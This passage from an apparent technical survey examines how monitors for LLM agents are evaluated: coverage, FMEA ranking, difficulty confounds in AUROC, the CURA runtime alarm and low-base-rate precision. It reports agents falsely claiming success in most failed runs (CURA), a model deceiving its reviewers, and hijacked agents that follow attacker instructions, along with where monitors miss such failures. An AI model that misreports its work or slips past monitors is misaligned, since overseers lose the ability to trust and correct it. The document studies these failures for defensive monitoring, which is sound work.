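|---|---|---|---|---|
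| Seaquest (arcade game) | 168 | 48% (29–68%) | 93% | 95% |
| Kangaroo (arcade game) | 22 | 45% (9–87%) | 91% | 82% |
| Adding and removing servers | 25 | 36% (8–71%) | 92% | 100% |
| AppWorld (daily report) | 28 | 11% (0–36%) | not available | 39% |
| Craftax (survival game) | 8 | 100% | 75% | 100% |

The general monitor caught about 88% of all 251 failures, but only 39% of those on AppWorld. It caught every failure in Craftax, but it also raised an alarm on 68% of ordinary days there, so its perfect detection rate is weak evidence that it can tell failures from ordinary days.

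Most of the evidence that Codex's checks missed was already in the records. Most of the misses disappeared when Cao and colleagues kept a program fixed and added checks on 32 randomly chosen relations between recorded quantities. Telling Codex that only a broken check would call it back also helped, raising recall with new programs from 31% to 94% in Seaquest and from 5% to 100% in AppWorld. Three open models given the same information had recall of at most 16%.

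A good result in a cell can also be false. In the personal-assistant system, 67 checks ran an empty piece of code and passed for months. The owner found them only after deliberately causing a violation that one of them should have caught. Wu reports that an alert for a total outage of the language model searched for a phrase the monitored program had never written. The alert had passed its test because the test supplied the phrase. A cell therefore needs a test on real output showing that the alarm goes off when the failure is present.

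### Monitors with different scope

A monitor can detect some defects only by comparing several runs or checking how the parts of a system fit together. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors with three scopes on an agent that examines financial documents for an audit. The agent had two known defects. It treated every document as an invoice, and the step that should have compared documents with one another received none.

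The researchers made 120 sets of ten documents. For 100 of them they also made a version with one planted error, such as a wrong total, which gave 220 runs and 10,453 findings:

| Scope | What the monitors compared | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Within a run | Documents in the same run | 10,136 |
| Across runs | One run with the others | 97 |
| Structural | Documents listed with documents processed | 220 |

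Nearly all the findings within runs came from the invoice defect, at about 46 per run. The cross-run monitors flagged 41% of runs for unusually incomplete extraction or odd timing. The structural monitor raised one finding in every run, but only because the simulator mistakenly counted hidden system files and so expected 20 documents instead of ten. The study therefore supports the claim that scope matters for the first two rows of the table, but it gives no example of a real defect that only the structural monitor found.

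None of the monitors distinguished the runs with planted errors from their clean versions. Boston and colleagues conclude that the agent's defects masked the errors and predict that errors will become detectable once someone repairs the agent. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. The monitors mostly measured things like completeness and timing, so they might miss a wrong total in a repaired agent too. Either way, the operator has to test those cells again after the repair.

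### Ranking failures by severity

Since nobody can test every cell, operators need a way to decide which ones come first. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method that aerospace, car and medical engineers use for this purpose. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) describes the usual steps:

1. List what the system is supposed to do.
2. For each function, list the ways it could fail.
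3. Find the possible causes of each failure.
4. Work out its effects, both on the part and on the whole system.
5. Score its severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect.
6. Propose actions to reduce the risk.

Engineers usually score from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst, and multiply the three scores into a risk priority number:

$$\text{risk priority number} = \text{severity} \times \text{occurrence} \times \text{difficulty of detection}$$

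For the online shop, the scores might look like this:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loops | 3 | 6 | 2 | 36 |
| Payment service drops a refund | 6 | 3 | 10 | 180 |
| Agent deletes the order database | 10 | 1 | 3 | 30 |

The detection score comes from the coverage table. A cell with 95% recall gets a low score, and a cell marked "cannot be seen" gets a 10. An untested cell should also get a 10, because a guess in the middle of the scale would reward the operator for not testing it.

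The example also shows a weakness of the method, since deleting the database ranks below looping. The scores only put failures in order, so a severity of 10 is not necessarily about three times as bad as a 3. An operator can avoid the problem by giving the most severe failures priority regardless of the product of their scores, much as Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a hard constraint.

Two recent works adapt failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to AI. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) links failure modes to their causes, observable signals and controls. If the analyst can't name an observable signal for a failure, the monitor probably can't see it, and the operator learns this before running a test. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies a version of FMEA to a model that has learned to deceive its reviewers. It rates the severity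 as catastrophic, the occurrence as low but not zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low. The occurrence score is largely a guess, but the other two are enough to rank the failure near the top.

Boston and colleagues used the severity part of FMEA to decide which findings a person should see. They adapted four levels from a US military standard: catastrophic, critical, marginal and negligible. Their software sent all 243 critical findings to a person and left the 10,210 marginal ones to automatic tracking. The full method also considers probability and exposure, which they had no basis for estimating from one test system.

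Of the 243 critical findings, 220 came from the simulator fault, so the reduction in work is less impressive than it looks. The researchers also set each monitor's severity level in advance, so the sorting is not evidence that the marginal findings were harmless. Those findings included all the evidence that the agent treated every document as an invoice, a defect that had to be fixed before the agent could do its job.

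### A list that is never complete

FMEA ranks only the failures that somebody has thought of, so published lists of failures are a reasonable place to start. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) built its taxonomy from 397 failure records in the literature and applied it to 1,196 failure episodes from GitHub.

The length of a list of failure modes depends on how finely it divides them. The MAST taxonomy has 14, while *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has 536 descriptions, derived from 1,244 failures by 22 combinations of model and supporting software. These descriptions distinguish an agent that plans an action without taking it from one that stops before saving a file. A coarser list would put both under "incomplete work", and a monitor that caught all of the first and none of the second would still get a respectable average detection rate.

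Huang and colleagues also test whether a suspected kind of failure recurs beyond one task. They build new tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change the subject, data or file format, and run the same agent again. If they have run at least three such tasks and the error recurs in at least two-thirds of them, they treat it as a tendency of the agent. An operator can use the same procedure to decide whether a strange failure should get its own column.

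A list that has nearly stopped growing can still be far from complete. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) explains this with the problem of counting animal species. If there are $K$ equally common kinds and an observer samples $n$ times, the expected number still unseen is

$$K\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)^n$$

If 50 kinds of failure are equally common, then after 100 observed failures an average of 50 × 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about seven kinds, will not have been seen. Real kinds of failure aren't equally common, and the rare ones take longer to appear.

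An operator can roughly estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind by counting the failures whose kind has been seen only once. Suppose an operator has 60 failures, and nine of them are the only example of their kind. If the operator removed one of the 60 at random, there would be a 9 in 60 chance that the remaining 59 included no others of its kind. The next failure therefore has about a 15% chance of being a new kind. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. It assumes that new failures arise in the same way as the old ones, which may not be true after a change of model.

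Few taxonomies report enough to make such estimates. Most give the final number of kinds of failure but not how that number grew as researchers examined more failures, according to *The Architecture of Errors* (2026). The paper proposes that the number grows logarithmically within one field of use, so that each doubling of the sample adds about the same number of kinds, but it presents this as a postulate that still needs testing.

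Who writes the test failures also matters. In Seaquest, the programs' own checks missed 39% of failures under changes written by Cao and colleagues, and 59% under changes written by separate AI sessions that had seen neither the programs nor the results. The two sets of changes may differ in other ways, but it would be sensible for an operator to have outsiders write some of the test failures and to keep those failures hidden from the monitor's builders.

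### Known patterns and new failures

Developers can claim that a monitor built from past incidents will catch those incidents if they happen again. The personal assistant's owner reviewed 15 incidents and found that the earlier checks could not have fully caught any of them, though they would have given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, this was because nobody had thought of that type of problem. Checks added afterwards blocked the same kind of failure in 13 of the 15. Wu's detector, built from the same corpus, caught all six known patterns in an offline test but none of four new ones.

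Training a model on known failures can make it worse at recognising others. *VerifyMAS* (2026) trained models on ten types of failure and tested them on four more. On some measures, an ordinary model did worse after this training than before. A model trained to check a written description of a failure against the evidence did better, but it was given a description of each new type, so the result applies to failures that somebody can already describe.

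A monitor that looks for anything unusual doesn't need a description of the failures, but it also raises alarms about harmless changes. Cao and colleagues' general monitor raised alarms in 40–69% of the cases in which the environment had changed but the program still worked, and in all such cases in Craftax.

The outcome rule did better because it doesn't depend on the cause of a failure. It caught 91–93% of failures in the two arcade games and in the server task, and raised alarms in at most 11% of the cases where the program still worked. An operator who can observe outcomes can therefore catch many failures that nobody has listed. But the rule couldn't be used in AppWorld, where the program can't observe whether its report is correct. Like any outcome check, it also misses an agent that reaches the right result by forbidden means.

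## Task complexity: separating failure from length and difficulty

A monitor can do well in every cell of a coverage table and still detect little more than task difficulty. Like the cost alarm, almost any measure that grows with the length of a run rises on hard tasks, where agents also fail more often. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) ran 27 models on 191 tool-use tasks, and for every model the failed runs averaged more tool calls than the successful ones.

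Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 short tasks and fails 50 of them, then attempts 1,000 long tasks and fails 400. Its monitor raises an alarm on every long task and on no short one:

| | Failed | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Long tasks (always an alarm) | 400 | 600 |
| Short tasks (never an alarm) | 50 | 950 |
| All tasks | 450 | 1,550 |

Recall is 400 of 450, or 89%, and the false-alarm rate is 600 of 1,550, or 39%. For the AUROC, a failed long run beats a successful short one, and two runs of the same length tie:

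$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{400 \times 950 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(400 \times 600 + 50 \times 950)}{450 \times 1{,}550} = 0.75$$

The monitor flags every long task, including all 400 failures and all 600 successes, and no short tasks, so its AUROC within each group is exactly 0.5. Its overall results look passable, but it can't help an operator tell whether a particular long run is going wrong.

### How much of a score is task difficulty

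The pairs of runs behind an AUROC are either two runs of the same task (or group of tasks) or two runs of different ones. The pooled figure is a weighted average of the two, where $w$ is the share of same-task pairs:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = w \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1 - w) \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

In the example, 41% of the pairs are within a group, where the AUROC is 0.5, and 59% are between groups, where it is 0.93. The weighted average is 0.75.

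Real benchmarks have hundreds of tasks instead of two groups, so $w$ is tiny. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) collected runs in which the same agent attempted the same task several times. Fewer than 0.07% of the pairs compared two attempts by one agent at one task. They scored each run by how often the agent's other attempts at that task failed. This score uses nothing from the run itself, yet it reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945 on 80,036 coding runs. Published AUROCs for monitors are often between 0.85 and 0.94.

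When the researchers compared only attempts by the same agent at the same task, early warnings nearly vanished, with most of the monitors they tested scoring between 0.50 and 0.55 in the first few steps. On 67,074 coding runs, Dubey's monitor reached 0.55 to 0.57 late in the run. The signal grows as a run continues. In one set of runs that all lasted at least ten turns, it rose from 0.509 after the first turn to 0.598 after the tenth. It was also stronger for weaker agents. Among 17 models, it was 0.832 for the weakest and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest.

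The same thing happens when a model reasons without tools. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) rebuilt a published method that predicts whether a model will solve a maths problem, using its internal states after four tokens. The AUROC was 0.849 when attempts were pooled across problems, but 0.496, about chance, among attempts at the same problem.

### Remedies and what they assume

Reporting results by difficulty band is the easiest remedy. In the example, it would replace one AUROC of 0.75 with two of 0.5. This assumes that tasks within a band are about equally hard and that the operator can assign the band before the run starts. LiveClawBench, one of the benchmarks that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used, has three difficulty tiers set by its designers, in which agents failed on 31%, 71% and 96% of runs.

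The band has to be based on the task rather than the run. If an agent gets stuck and spends 60 steps on a task that normally takes 10, sorting by actual length groups that run with other 60-step runs, where it looks ordinary. This removes a real sign of failure along with the confound.

Matching goes further by comparing failed and successful runs of the same task. When Mehtiyev and Assunção did this in their coding study, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6. But those runs came from different agents, and a weak agent may give up sooner. Holding the agent fixed as well requires the same agent to attempt each task repeatedly. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared such repeated attempts, the amount of text an agent had produced and read by its tenth turn or earlier predicted failure no better than chance (AUROC 0.50).

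Matching discards a lot of data, because it keeps only tasks on which the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. These made up 22% to 41% of the tasks in the collections studied. The result therefore doesn't cover tasks on which the agent always fails, which may be the ones the operator worries about most.

An operator without repeated attempts can remove the part of a score that length explains, as Naagarajan and Streif did with their internal-state signal. The usual method is to fit a straight line relating score to length. *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis* (Janes, Longton and Pepe, 2009), which deals with medical tests, fits the line only to people without the disease. For agents, that means fitting it only to successful runs, so that the line describes how the score changes with length when nothing is wrong. The method assumes that this relationship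 is linear. Like sorting by actual length, it also removes some of the evidence of failure if failure makes runs longer.

Another option is to accept difficulty as a predictor and measure what the monitor adds to it. On LiveClawBench, an agent's record on its other attempts at a task predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.894. Features of the current run alone reached 0.726, and both together reached 0.923. Adding the run's features therefore raised the AUROC by only 0.029, even though they covered the whole run.

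None of these remedies works if the labels depend on length. If an LLM judge tends to mark long runs as failures, any signal that grows with length will agree with its labels, whatever happened in the runs. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that a bias shared by the score and the label shifts the AUROC systematically, so more data won't remove the error.

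### Thresholds and false-alarm rates by band

A longer run also gives a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates the effect for a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of healthy steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run of $n$ steps is $1 - 0.95^n$, which is 40% for ten steps and 64% for twenty. Real steps are not independent, so the true figure could be lower, but a threshold that seems strict for a single step can be far too loose for a long run.

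Separate thresholds for short and long tasks correct for the difference in length. Janes and colleagues choose each group's threshold so that the same share of healthy cases exceeds it. Suppose 5% of successful short tasks take more than 20 steps and 5% of successful long tasks take more than 90. With those limits, a monitor would flag a short task at step 25 but not a long task at step 60.

This assumes that the operator has enough successful runs in every band. To be 95% confident that a threshold's false-alarm rate is at most 5%, the operator needs at least 59 independent successes per band, or 295 for five bands, even if none of them triggers an alarm. This is because 59 is the smallest whole number $n$ for which $0.95^n$ is below 0.05. Reporting the false-alarm rate for each band is still useful with fewer runs, because an overall limit allows large differences between bands. In the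 example, a monitor with an overall false-alarm rate of 10% could raise all 155 of its false alarms on long tasks, which would be 26% of the successful long runs.

### Two meanings of calibration

"Calibration" has two meanings. Calibrating a *threshold* means choosing the score at which the alarm goes off so that, say, at most 5% of successful runs trigger it, which requires only successful runs. Calibrating a *probability* means adjusting the scores so that, for example, about 30% of runs with a score of 0.3 fail. This requires failed runs as well, and the result depends on the base rate of failure.

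A monitor can estimate the probability of failure correctly without distinguishing failed runs from successful ones of similar length. In the example, a monitor could score every short task 0.05 and every long task 0.40. These scores match the failure rates overall and in each group, but every run in a group gets the same score. A score of 0.225 for all 2,000 runs would also match the overall failure rate, but it would be far too high for short tasks and far too low for long ones.

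A well-chosen threshold doesn't guarantee detection either. In one of Gao's experiments, a monitor that read a model's activations ranked attempts with an AUROC of 0.92. At the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent had followed an attacker's instructions. Thresholds meant for 10% false alarms produced false alarm rates of 19% to 20% on new cases. Each case in that experiment was a set of ten attempts at one task, which is a harsher test than single runs.

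*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) finds that setting a single threshold on an existing signal is a simple and effective way to control risk, but acknowledges that the quality of the signal limits how well such a monitor works.

### CURA and the agent that never admitted failure

*CURA* (Certified Runtime Alarms for Computer-Use Agents), a paper from August 2026, compares a monitor with length more carefully than most. The monitored agent operates a desktop computer by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. One model, qwen3.7-plus, plays three roles: a gate that checks whether the task is possible, a planner, and an executor that has up to 100 steps. The researchers ran the agent once on each of 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark that uses real applications. The agent fully solved 290 tasks and failed 71.

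Of the 71 failed runs, 64 ended with a claim of success. Six others ran out of steps, and a content filter stopped the remaining one. The executor had a tool for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls. Only three of the 64 false claims mentioned any obstacle, although the agent had often noticed trouble earlier. In one browser task, the agent wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles", then reported that it was done. That run scored zero.

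The instructions may be partly to blame, because they reserved the failure tool for unrecoverable errors and told the executor not to question the gate's verdict. The gate wrongly let through seven impossible tasks, and on four of them the executor wrote in its reasoning that the task was impossible but deferred to the gate. A much smaller model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, reported failure 142 times on the same tasks, but only 45% of its success claims were true, compared with 81% for the main agent.

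The main agent's success claims were also less reliable after long runs. Claims made within ten steps were right 88% of the time, compared with 41% for those made after more than fifty steps.

CURA makes no model calls of its own and needs no access to activations. Its signals come from four families:

- **Effort:** the number of tokens the agent writes and the number of steps it takes.
- **Reasoning:** sixteen phrases such as "not working" and "different approach", cases where the agent announces a new approach but repeats a recent action, and use of the Escape key.
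- **Execution:** how far a step's duration, text length and effect on the screen lie from those of successful steps of the same type.
- **Vision:** how much the next screenshot differs from the one a simple model, fitted on successful runs, predicts.

The researchers combined eight of these signals into one score for each finished run:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Tokens and steps | 0.794 |
| Total tokens alone | 0.802 |
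| All four families (eight signals) | 0.828 |
| Twelve signals without tokens or steps | 0.808 |

The combined score beats the token count by 0.026, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.101). In a stricter test, the researchers refitted the models and reselected the signals within each cross-validation fold. The combined score then fell to 0.802, the same as the token count's.

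The result without tokens and steps suggests that other signals carry similar information, but run length still affects that score. One signal in the set of eight is the largest surprise in a run, which tends to be higher in longer runs because they contain more values. The agent also attempted each task only once, so $w$ is zero and every pair behind these AUROCs compares two different tasks. The AUROCs therefore can't show whether CURA detects runs that are going wrong or tasks that are hard. Differences between tasks must explain some of the result, because signals from the gate, before the executor had done anything, already gave an AUROC of 0.688.

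### A threshold certified on successful runs

For live use, CURA feeds six signals into a running-sum alarm like the one described earlier, with an allowance of 0.5 per step. The researchers set its threshold with a procedure called Learn-then-Test:

1. Split the successful runs into two sets.
2. Use the first set to fit everything that describes normal behaviour, then freeze it.
3. Start from a very high threshold and count the false alarms on the second set.
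4. Test whether the count is low enough to reject the hypothesis that the true false-alarm rate exceeds the limit, say 10%.
5. If it is, lower the threshold and test again. Stop at the first threshold that doesn't pass, and keep the last one that did.

With 100 successful runs in the second set and a limit of 10%, a threshold may raise at most four false alarms. If the true rate were 10%, four or fewer would occur only 2.4% of the time, but five or fewer would occur 5.8% of the time, above the 5% the test allows. The actual false-alarm rate is therefore usually well below the limit.

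The certificate guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the false alarm rate on successful runs is within the limit. It requires no failed runs, which helps when failures are rare, but this also means it guarantees nothing about how many failures the monitor will catch. It applies only to new runs that resemble the ones used to set the threshold. To check it, the researchers split the 290 successful runs into three sets 200 times and measured false alarms on the third set each time. The rate exceeded the 10% limit in 4.5% of the splits, close to the 5% the method allows.

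At the 10% limit, the alarm caught 30 of the 71 failures (42.3%), and it did so a median of 31 steps before the run ended. It flagged 6.6% of the successful runs. The researchers also set thresholds in the same way for two trivial alarms, a running sum of tokens and a plain limit on steps. This is the recall of each:

| Limit on false alarms | CURA | Running sum of tokens | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
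| 5% | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 20% | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

CURA was tested on splits with fresh successes, while the two trivial alarms were tested on the runs used to set their thresholds, so the comparison is slightly unfair to CURA. At the 10% limit, CURA's lead is about five failures out of 71, which could easily be chance. At 20%, it catches about 13 more than the token alarm but only about seven more than the step limit. This is better evidence than the AUROCs of finished runs, but it comes from one agent and one benchmark. On the smaller model, adding the execution and vision signals to length lowered the AUROC from 0.784 to 0.768.

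The researchers also reran 70 of the failed tasks, calling in a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, whenever the alarm went off. It went off in 38 of the reruns, and the agent solved 23 tasks. The agent also solved 23 when Claude Opus 5 was the planner for all 70. The researchers didn't test calling in Claude Opus 5 at random moments, so the alarm's own contribution is unclear.

When the researchers applied the unchanged monitor to runs with the stronger planner, the AUROC was 0.717 and the false-alarm rate tripled. The only runs with this planner that the paper describes are reruns of tasks the original agent had failed. Part of the increase in false alarms may therefore come from harder tasks, on which even successful runs are long, rather than from the planner.

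### Why short, quiet failures escape

Recall at the 10% limit varied widely between applications:

| Type of task | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Several applications | 17 of 28 (61%) | 7 of 65 (11%) |
| Spreadsheet | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3 of 37 (8%) |
| Browser | 2 of 9 (22%) | 1 of 37 (3%) |
| Document | 0 of 3 | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Media player | 0 of 2 | 1 of 15 (7%) |

The two zeros come from five failures, so the true recall on these tasks could be as high as about 50%. But the pattern fits a running sum, which needs time to build up. The certified threshold was 16.97, and the scores average about zero on successful runs. With the allowance of 0.5, a run's scores must average about 2.2 to cross the threshold within ten steps. Over 50 steps, an average of 0.84 is enough. Half of the failed runs ended within 23 steps.

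A lower threshold catches more of the short failures. At the 20% limit, the threshold falls to 5.47, so a ten-step run needs an average of only about 1.05 to trigger the alarm. Recall rises to 61%, but the alarm also flags 16% of successful runs. A threshold that starts low and rises during the run might do better, but the operator would have to set it separately for each step, using successful runs of many lengths.

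No threshold helps detect a failure when the steps look normal. In one document task, the agent's plan rested on wrong assumptions about the required style, and the executor carried it out without problems. The result would have scored 0.29, whereas the same executor scored 0.99 when given the right content. The headphones refund was short, and its steps also looked normal. *CURA* concludes that such failures need a separate check when the agent claims to be done.

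### When length is a fair warning

For some decisions, a long run is a reason to worry whatever the cause. Suppose the operator in the first example has time to review 1,000 of the 2,000 runs. Reviewing the long tasks would find 400 failures, compared with about 225 for a random selection, so the choice is useful even though it reveals nothing about individual runs. Difficulty is also a good guide to where to spend computing time. In a replay of recorded runs by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, a policy that favoured tasks predicted to be easy and to use few tokens solved 162 tasks with two million tokens, compared with 53 for one that took tasks in turn. The policy was given each task's average token use in advance, which a real operator would have to estimate.

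The objection does not hold when the alarm stops the run. Stopping every long task in the example would prevent 400 failures but also 600 successes. CURA's signals are better than that, but in a simulation with the threshold set for 10% false alarms, stopping at the alarm saved 28% of the tokens and reduced the share of solved tasks from 80% to 72%.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learn then Bet* that the common practice of limiting the number of turns can stop runs that would have succeeded. Their alternative learns combinations of simple conditions, such as a repeated action together with a failed tool call, and stops the run once enough evidence builds up. On coding tasks with a small model, it saved 34% of the tokens but also stopped 13.6% of the runs that would have succeeded. A loop or a departure from the expected path is also a weak reason to stop a run, because 51%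 of 1,294 successful runs in *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) contained at least one of these.

Length is more informative when the operator compares it with the usual length for the same task, but how much more depends on the task. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming jobs, ranked attempts at each task by the tokens they used. The fifth that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time and the fifth that used the most passed 8.3%, a difference too small to justify an alarm. But on one task that involved rewriting code for a different software library, passing attempts used a median of 2.2 million tokens and failing ones 19.5 million. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) compared attempts at the same round of a programming job and found that failing ones produced 1.1 to 3.1 times as much text as passing ones. It warns that a messy workspace could cause both the extra text and the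 failure.

How long a failed attempt lasts also depends on the agent. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a benchmark of scientific programming, a Qwen model's failed attempts averaged 48.5 minutes and often ran out of time. Claude Haiku's averaged 7.7 minutes and never ran out of time. A time limit that catches many of the Qwen model's failures would therefore miss most of Haiku's.

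## Rare failures: false alarms, missed failures and how much evidence is needed

Agents in benchmarks fail on a large share of their tasks, but a company would normally deploy an agent only if it fails rarely. Suppose one run in 10,000 fails, and the monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Out of 1,000,000 runs, 100 fail and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 successful runs, which adds 9,999 false alarms. Only 0.9% of the 10,089 alarms are real.

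The general formula divides the share of runs that fail and trigger an alarm by the share of all runs that trigger one:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{base rate} \times \text{recall}}{\text{base rate} \times \text{recall} + (1 - \text{base rate}) \times \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

The same monitor would look very different at other base rates:

| Base rate | Precision | False-alarm rate at which half the alarms would be real |
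|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 0.09% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.009% |

A certified false-alarm limit of 10%, like the one in *CURA*, would be about 1,000 times too loose for the last row.

### The base-rate fallacy

People who hear that a test is 99% accurate tend to ignore how rare the condition is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this to software that detects break-ins to computer networks. In its example, a small site produces 1,000,000 log records and has two break-ins a day, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 2 affected records in 100,000.

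Even a detector that catches every break-in would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of break-ins, 58% of its alarms would still be real. But if it caught every break-in and its false-alarm rate rose to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Axelsson concludes that false alarms, not missed break-ins, limit such a system.

Part of the reason is how people respond to false alarms. Axelsson cites research on power stations and paper mills suggesting that most operators stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false. Nobody had yet run such experiments in computer security, and the figure of two break-ins a day is an assumption, so the exact results matter less than how they are calculated.

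### Agent monitors at lower base rates

Published tests contain so many failures that they rarely reveal this problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or abnormal agents. In the test sets that mixed normal and abnormal runs, 16% to 86% of runs were abnormal.

If attackers hijacked 2% of runs, a simple statistical model with an AUROC of 0.879 would flag 203 of every 1,000 runs. Its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every correct one.

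AUROC was also a poor guide to which monitor would give usable alarms. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a published monitor in which a language model judges whether each action serves a goal the user didn't set. On recorded runs from AgentDojo, a security benchmark, its AUROC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 10% with Llama and 32% with Claude, because the Llama version flagged 17.3% of harmless runs and the Claude version flagged 3.8%. On another benchmark, the Llama version had higher precision, 7% against 5%.

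Precision also depends on which harmless runs the monitor checks. The statistical model flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of those the benchmark's designers had deliberately made difficult. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if every harmless run were ordinary and 3.9% if every one were difficult. An operator whose customers often make odd but legitimate requests should expect precision closer to 3.9%.

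A monitor that raises no false alarms in testing may still have low precision when attacks are rare. One text classifier flagged none of 825 harmless runs, but Abbasi and colleagues could conclude only that its false-alarm rate was at most about 0.4%. That guarantees a precision of at least 77% if 2% of runs are attacks, but the guaranteed minimum falls below 2% if one run in 10,000 is an attack. The classifier had also learned the wording of the benchmark's templates, and on AgentDojo it was no better than chance.

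The best judge in *StepShield* (2026), a study of monitors for rogue agents, caught 95.4% of rogue runs and flagged 5.6% of the others. Since 8.1% of the test runs were rogue, 60% of its alarms were real. If 1 in 10,000 runs were rogue and the judge caught and falsely flagged runs at the same rates, 0.17% of its alarms would be real.

A low base rate doesn't change which of two monitors has the higher precision, provided each monitor's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same. *HALLMARK* (2026) explains, for tools that check citations, that the ranking by precision depends only on each tool's ratio of recall to false-alarm rate. Testing on a benchmark with many failures can therefore identify the more precise monitor, even if the benchmark's precision figures are far too high for settings where failures are rare.

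### Ranking runs for review

A precision of 0.9% is far too low for an alarm that interrupts someone, but the monitor still makes failures much easier to find. Reviewers would read about 112 flagged runs for each failure, compared with 10,000 if they chose runs at random. An operator can therefore decide how many runs reviewers have time to read and give them the highest-scoring ones.

This works well for failures that can be fixed later. If a reviewer finds the missing headphones refund the next morning, the shop can still pay it. It doesn't help when an agent is about to delete a database. In that case, the operator needs an alarm with very few false positives or a rule that blocks the action.

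A monitor used to rank runs should be judged by how many failures reach the top of the list. AUROC can be misleading here too. If every failed run scores higher than exactly 99% of successful runs, the AUROC is 0.99. But if 100 of 1,000,000 runs failed, 9,999 successful runs would still rank above every failure, and a team that read the top 1,000 would find no failures.

A second automatic check can also reduce false alarms. Suppose a check with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% examines only the 10,089 flagged runs. If its errors are unrelated to the monitor's, 81 real failures and about 100 false alarms remain, and precision rises to 45%. If both checks rely on the same misleading tool reply, the gain will be smaller.

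### Why reviewing only the flagged runs isn't enough

Whether people respond to alarms or read a ranked list, they mostly see runs that the monitor found suspicious. Suppose they review every flagged run out of 1,000,000 and find this:

| | Failed | Successful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,910 | 10,000 |
| Not flagged | unknown | unknown | 990,000 |

The precision is 0.9%, but the recall is unknown because nobody has looked at the runs that the monitor passed. The monitor detected 90 failures and missed an unknown number, so its recall could be anywhere from close to zero to 100%. A month without alarms is no better as evidence, for the same reason.

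Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias*. Doctors usually order a biopsy only if a cheaper test looks abnormal, so few patients with a normal result learn whether they have the disease. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, a review of 112 studies in major medical journals found verification bias in 54% of them.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, 75 of whom have a biopsy, and the biopsies find cancer in 50 of the 75. Of the 400 patients with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, and five of the 40 have cancer. If researchers count only the patients who had biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

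To correct this, they have to scale each group up to its full size. The 100 abnormal scans would include about 100 × 50/75 = 67 cancers, and the 400 normal ones would include 400 × 5/40 = 50. The scan's recall is then 67 out of 117, or 57%.

The corrected recall depends heavily on those five cancers. It would be 77% with two, 87% with one and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers therefore consider the standard corrections inadequate when researchers find few missed cases.

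The correction also assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, having a biopsy is unrelated to having cancer. An operator would violate this assumption by reviewing unflagged runs only after a customer complained. Those runs fail more often than other unflagged runs, so applying their failure rate to all unflagged runs would overstate how many failures the monitor misses.

### What a clean audit can prove

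The direct remedy is to read a random sample of unflagged runs. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 of the 990,000 and find no failures. If a share $p$ of the unflagged runs had failed, the chance of seeing none in $n$ runs would be $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

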